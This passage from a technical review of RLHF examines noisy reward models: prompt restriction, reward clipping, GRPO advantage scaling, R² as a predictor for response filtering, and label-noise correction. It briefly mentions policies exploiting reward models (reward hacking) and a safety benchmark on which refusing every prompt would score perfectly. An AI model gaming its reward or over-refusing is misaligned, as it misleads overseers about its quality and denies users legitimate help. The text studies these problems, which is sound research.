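Some recent training recipes deal with unreliable preference rewards by restricting the prompts instead of the responses. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe an NVIDIA recipe that runs RLHF before separate stages for precise instructions, maths and code. They found that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse, because the rewards were misleading, so they took the RLHF prompts from that data.

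They also removed maths and competitive programming prompts, because later stages could check those answers with a program. In an early experiment, leaving the maths prompts in lowered the score on AIME 2025, a maths competition, by 2%, even though their reward model had scored 98.4% on the reasoning section of RewardBench, higher than its 93.9% on safety. A high score on RewardBench's prepared pairs of answers therefore didn't guarantee that the reward was good enough to train on.

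For the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, RLHF raised the score on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests with answers judged by GPT-4, from 70.0 to 90.1. It also raised a coding score from 56.7 to 67.2 without any competitive programming prompts. Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute this to shorter, less repetitive answers. But accuracy on IFEval, which checks explicit constraints such as length and format, fell from 70.8% to 50.1%. They attribute this partly to a conflict between scoring well with the reward model and meeting the constraints. Restricting the prompts to familiar ones therefore didn't stop the reward from making the policy worse at a related task.

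Limiting extreme rewards helped in the same project. With a small, 7-billion-parameter reward model, RLHF tended to produce longer answers and then collapse. The researchers subtracted each group's mean reward, divided the result by the group's standard deviation and applied tanh, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. A response one standard deviation above the mean then gets 0.76, while a response three standard deviations above gets 0.995, only about 1.3 times as much. With this change, the best checkpoint before collapse came after 950 steps instead of 550.

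The ArenaHard score rose from 48.7 to 50.8, but the style-adjusted score fell from 46.6 to 45.8. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without this method or a KL penalty. The method reduces the influence of extreme rewards, whereas best-worst filtering makes them more common in the training data. It helped most with the less reliable reward model. The experiment didn't include a rank filter, so it doesn't show which approach is better.

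The developers changed how they scored responses for the successor model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes an RLHF stage in which a large language model compares every pair of responses to a prompt, reasoning about the two before scoring and ranking them. A group of eight responses therefore requires 28 comparisons. This method uses computation to make each reward more accurate rather than to generate responses that will be discarded. The prompts again come largely from human preference data, with some synthetic safety prompts added.

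*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar choice at Amazon. The team used an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family for RLHF and considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts. They first removed empty or defective examples, then scored the remaining responses.

| Dataset | Usable pairs | Average score, preferred response | Average score, rejected response | Gap |
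|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 |

HelpSteer3 had the widest gap, so choosing the dataset with the most contrast would have meant choosing it. In training on HelpSteer3, however, reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Chang and colleagues concluded that the reward model couldn't reliably score HelpSteer3's more complex prompts, and they chose HH-RLHF, which had the narrowest gap. The scores in the table are for responses already in the datasets, and the gaps might have been different among the policy's own responses.

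The researchers also removed defective examples from HH-RLHF, because training on all of its prompts noticeably damaged coding and instruction following. After training on the remaining prompts with a penalty for long answers, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. They wanted this stage to make responses more harmless as well as more helpful, but their main results include no safety benchmark.

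An earlier stage of the same project shows how a prompt filter can increase the effect of noise. Chang and colleagues trained the model to answer questions by searching the web, and a language model graded the final answers. The grader gave partial credit and sometimes gave the same answer different grades. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly one to three times in eight attempts. This left about 2,200 hard but solvable questions, so often only one response in a group succeeded.

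In a group of 16, GRPO gives a lone success an advantage of 3.75, whether it beat the others by a full point or by 0.1 points of partial credit. On hard questions, a small grading error could therefore count as much as a real solution, so the researchers followed Dr. GRPO and stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a paired comparison, the version without this division scored higher at every matched evaluation, with scores of 55.8 to 64.8 on held-out questions, against 49.7 to 58.7 for the version with it.

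## Predicting whether a filter will help before training

Chang and colleagues learned only after training on HelpSteer3's prompts that their reward model couldn't score them. A test on responses from the starting policy would take far less compute, and Zhang and colleagues propose R² as that test.

### How well R² predicted the results on code

Zhang and colleagues report R² and test scores for eleven strategies. PPO-top, PPO-top-random and PPO-top-bottom are the threshold versions of best-of-N, best-random and best-worst. The three PPO-pow strategies draw each response with probability proportional to |reward|^k. Rewards run from −1 to 1, so with k = 3 the strategy is 27 times as likely to draw a response scoring 0.9 or −0.9 as one scoring 0.3.

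| Strategy | R² | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-worst | 0.952 | 82.4 | 76.2 |
| PPO-pow-3 | 0.946 | 81.9 | 76.5 |
| PPO-pow-2 | 0.939 | 81.3 | 75.4 |
| PPO-top-bottom | 0.927 | 81.7 | 75.4 |
| PPO-pow-1 | 0.926 | 81.0 | 74.2 |
| PPO-top-random | 0.889 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| PPO-M (no filter) | 0.886 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| Best-random | 0.841 | 82.9 | 75.9 |
| PPO-S (no filter) | 0.782 | 78.1 | 73.8 |
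| PPO-top | 0.621 | 80.5 | 71.2 |
| Best-of-N | 0.454 | 75.8 | 71.7 |

Across all eleven strategies, R² correlates with the HumanEval score at 0.80 and with the MBPP score at 0.88. Much of this correlation comes from best-of-N and PPO-top, the two filters that keep only high-scoring responses. Without best-of-N, the HumanEval correlation falls to 0.47, which could easily arise by chance with ten strategies. Without both filters, the MBPP correlation falls to 0.57.

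A developer who knows that PPO needs some bad examples would already rule out those two filters and would want R² to rank the rest. If we also leave out PPO-S, which generates only one response per prompt, the HumanEval correlation among the remaining eight is −0.28. Another table in the paper gives best-random's R² as 0.922, which would change the correlation to +0.35, so the sign depends on which table is correct. The eight HumanEval scores also span only about two points, and no criterion could reliably predict differences that small.

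R² was also misleading for best-random, the filter that did best on HumanEval. Best-random has a lower R² in this table than unfiltered PPO-M, but it scored 2.1 points higher on HumanEval and 0.9 higher on MBPP. PPO-pow-1 has a higher R² than PPO-M but gained only 0.2 points on HumanEval and lost 0.8 on MBPP. Still, the strategy with the highest R², best-worst, came within half a point of the best result on both benchmarks. R² seems good enough to rule out a bad filter, but not to show that a filter will beat training on all the samples. Harm-aware accuracy was also a weak predictor when Shang and colleagues used it to compare reward models.

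### Errors that R² hides

A filter that drops middling responses raises R² through the extreme-groups effect, and larger groups raise it too. If V is the variance in actual scores that the reward explains, E the variance of the error on one response and n the group size, then roughly

R² = V / (V + E/n)

For the same reward model, with V = 0.24 and E = 0.76, R² is 0.24 for single responses, 0.76 for groups of ten and 0.94 for groups of 50. Group size may also explain why PPO-S and PPO-M have different values in the table, although neither filters anything. A fair comparison between filters needs groups of equal size, but a filter that discards responses leaves fewer for each group.

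Another problem is that the groups mix responses to different prompts, while policy filtration ranks responses to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model's scores depend only on how hard a coding problem is, apart from small random variation. Answers score about 0.9 on easy problems, 0.5 on medium ones and 0.1 on hard ones. If the pass rates are 90%, 60% and 30%, the three points lie on a straight line and R² is 1, but the ranking of five answers to any one problem is random.

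*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a milder version of this with GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all responses, but at only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores, so agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47 (0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19)). Choosing GPT-5's top-scoring response to each prompt achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved.

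To fix this for a rank filter, developers can subtract each prompt's average from both the rewards and the actual scores before calculating R². But the same subtraction can do harm when a filter compares scores across prompts, as Pre-PPO does. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled 1,512 responses to 378 HelpSteer prompts and kept the 30% that each of six reward models scored highest. On a scale from 0 to 4, people had rated the kept responses 3.20 to 3.33 on average, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. When the researchers subtracted from each score the reward model's average for other responses to the same prompt, rankings within prompts stayed the same, but the average rating of the kept responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

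Scores therefore carried useful information about differences between prompts, even though Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine those differences. The largest loss was for a reward model trained only on pairs. But the information isn't always sound. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores but almost none of the variation in human ratings.

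A change in training can also make a reward model better at ordering responses within a prompt but worse at selecting them across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. The larger ones trained without it ordered slightly more pairs correctly within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses they selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower. Developers should therefore test a reward model on the kind of comparison their filter makes. Better selection may not produce a better policy. In a preliminary experiment, policies trained on data chosen with and without the subtraction performed about equally well.

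### Substitutes for unit tests

R² needs actual scores, which unit tests supplied for code. For a preference-based task, the closest equivalent is the average rating from several people. Its reliability is the share of variation in ratings that reflects differences between responses rather than between raters. If one rater has reliability s, the average of k raters has reliability

k × s / (1 + (k − 1) × s)

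For HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate s at 0.48, though other methods give estimates as high as 0.78. With s = 0.48, three raters give a reliability of 0.73, five give 0.82 and ten give 0.90. Reliability also limits R² on single responses, so even a perfect reward model would reach only about 0.73 against three raters. Collecting ten ratings per response for a sample as large as the HumanEval one would require 16,400 ratings, and their average would still include any bias that all the raters share.

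A second reward model costs much less. If it disagrees with the first about which responses are best, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement may only mean that both learned the same bias, as could also happen with the two halves of Bai and colleagues' data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends watching during training for disagreement among verifiers, and for responses with unusually high rewards that independent checks only weakly support. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) notes that reward models trained on fixed data become easier to exploit once the policy moves away from that data, so a single test before training isn't enough.

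Published benchmark scores take even less work to use. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 strongly predicted how well a reward model chose the best of several responses. After RLHF, however, the results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family. Razin and colleagues prove that the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's. A forecast should therefore use responses from the policy that developers intend to train.

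A stronger language model can also stand in for human raters, if someone checks it against labels. GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in two-thirds of Landesberg's pairs because it used only about 20 different scores. In a separate test, asking GPT-5 to compare the two responses in each pair directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible gain it achieved from 21% to 61%.

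Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested whether a judge's high scores are equally reliable across tasks. Their judge gives the probability that an answer is correct. Of the answers it scored above 0.9, 87% were correct in maths, 94% in general knowledge and 91% in following precise instructions, but only 76% in graduate-level science and 74% in code. They suggest that a judge that reads code without running it can't determine which hidden tests the code will fail.

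The judge's calibration also depended on difficulty. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on hard maths problems, the judge gave the policy's answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. About a hundred labels from the new task can partly correct this. On code, they reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 14 percentage points to 9. All these tasks had known answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the correction works for advice or safety.

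### Using a small set of clean labels

A small set of carefully checked labels can improve the reward model as well as test it. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) converted the ratings of individual responses in three datasets to "good" or "bad". They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, at rates that varied from response to response.

CleanRM uses a second network to estimate two error rates for each response. One is μ, the chance that a good response carries the label "bad", and the other is ν, the chance that a bad one carries the label "good". Training adjusts these estimates until the corrected labels match the clean labels of similar responses. The reward model then learns from a corrected loss. For a response labelled "good", this is

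corrected loss = ((1 − ν) × loss if good − μ × loss if bad) / (1 − μ − ν)

For a response labelled "bad", the two losses and the two error rates swap places. If the estimated error rates are right, the corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the true labels. This method keeps every response, unlike a filter.

Pan and colleagues calculated R² on single responses with clean test labels. CleanRM raised it from −0.19 to 0.34 on HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings, from 0.38 to 0.48 on UltraFeedback's overall scores, and from 0.65 to 0.80 on PKU-SafeRLHF's harm severity ratings. The HelpSteer values are low partly because only one person rated each response.

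They then used six reward models trained on the safety data to train two policies with GRPO. The table compares each reward model's R² with the policies' safety scores, averaged over three sets of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The four methods listed between the uncorrected model and CleanRM are other ways of handling noisy labels.

| Reward model | R² on safety labels | Safety, Qwen3-8B | Safety, Llama-3.1-8B |
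|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.652 | 0.516 | 0.461 |
| FasTEN | 0.733 | 0.555 | 0.514 |
| NDX | 0.757 | 0.584 | 0.554 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.769 | 0.607 | 0.574 |
| TrainRef | 0.771 | 0.623 | 0.589 |
| CleanRM | 0.803 | 0.686 | 0.618 |

R² ranks the six reward models in the same order as the safety scores, for both policies and on each of the three sets. This is better evidence for R² than the code results, and it comes from a preference-based task. But it shows that R² can help choose a reward model, not that it can help choose a filter.

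The safety scores also have a weakness, because a policy that refused every prompt would have scored 1. The language model that judged the responses counted any refusal as safe, and the tests contained only prompts meant to provoke harm. Pan and colleagues trained for only 20 steps to avoid over-optimising the reward, so the results don't show whether R² measured at the start can predict what happens later in training.

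### The reward model's own uncertainty

A reward model can also estimate how reliable each of its scores is. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward model that predicts a range of likely ratings for each response. The middle of the range is the reward. The researchers use held-out data to set the width so that the range contains the true rating about 90% of the time.

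The method then changes how GRPO uses the rewards. It converts the width of each range into a noise variance for that response. Subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards leaves an estimate of the real differences between responses, the signal variance. Each advantage is then multiplied by

weight = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of this response)

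With a signal variance of 1, a response with a noise variance of 0.25 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with a noise variance of 4 gets 0.2. Policy filtration would favour the top-ranked response even if its noise variance were high. This weighting reduces the influence of such a response, and it leaves a moderate reward nearly unchanged if the noise variance is low.

The researchers tested the uncertainty estimates by comparing the half of the test responses that had the narrowest ranges to a random half scored by an ordinary reward model.

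| Dataset | R², random half | R², most confident half | Mean squared error, random half | Mean squared error, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.543 | 0.611 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.794 | 1.481 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.985 | 0.173 | 0.013 |

The extreme-groups effect can't explain these gains. Dividing the mean squared error by 1 − R² gives the variance of the ratings, which was smaller in the confident half on all three datasets. On UltraFeedback, it fell from 3.39 to 1.86. A narrower range of ratings lowers R² by itself, yet R² rose. Some of the improvement may come from training the reward model differently.

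These results support part of the case for filtering, since some rewards for helpfulness and safety are more reliable than others and a reward model can help identify the reliable ones. The results don't show that these are the highest and lowest rewards. Plotting the width of the range against the reward would test that.

According to the paper's abstract, the method also reduces reward hacking and improves alignment, but the experiments test only the reward model, not a trained policy. Uncertainty estimates can't reveal a bias that all raters share. The 90% guarantee applies only to responses like those in the held-out data, and a policy's responses become less like them as training continues.

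### Task properties to measure

A developer can get most of the necessary measurements from one sample of responses. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and the reward model ranks them. Several people then compare pairs taken from different parts of each ranking, without seeing the rewards. Distinguishing a reward model accuracy of 75% from 80% takes about 560 pairs from each part of the ranking, if the pairs are independent. Repeating the comparison during training would show whether that accuracy has changed.

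The table lists six properties that could affect whether filtering helps. The last column separates effects that experiments have shown from those supported only by argument.

| Property | Expected effect on filtering | How to measure it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary or graded quality | With graded quality, middling responses can still be useful, which favours best-random over best-worst. With an accurate right-or-wrong reward, filtering mainly saves computation. | Have people rate middle-ranked responses and see whether the ratings form two clusters or a continuous range. | Experiments on maths for accurate right-or-wrong rewards. Mostly argument for graded quality, plus one experiment with preference pairs. |
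| Rater agreement | Filtering helps more when people agree, because the ranking then has a clearer standard to match. | Collect several ratings per response and calculate their reliability. | Argument. |
| Random or shared error | Filtering helps if random errors fall mostly in the middle of the ranking. Best-worst can do harm if they fall at the ends. With shared bias, filtering speeds up both improvement and reward hacking. | Check whether the reward's errors follow length, tone or another feature across prompts. | Experiments with artificial noise for random error. Argument for shared bias. |
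| Accuracy at the extremes | Filtering helps more when the highest and lowest scores are reliable. Errors at the top do the most harm. | Compare the reward with people's choices at the top, middle and bottom of each ranking. | Experiments show that wide score gaps are usually more accurate. The effect on filtering is argument. |
| Reward spread within a prompt | A wide spread speeds up learning if it reflects quality. If the responses are equally good, filtering selects the largest errors. | Compare the spread of rewards within each prompt with the disagreement between several reward models. | Theory, and experiments on maths and images. Little direct evidence on text preferences. |
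| Distance of the policy from the reward model's training data | Filtering becomes riskier as the distance grows, because high scores become less reliable. | Track the KL divergence, the gap between the training reward and a held-out reward model, and new human ratings. | Experiments show that rewards become less reliable. The effect on filtering is argument. |
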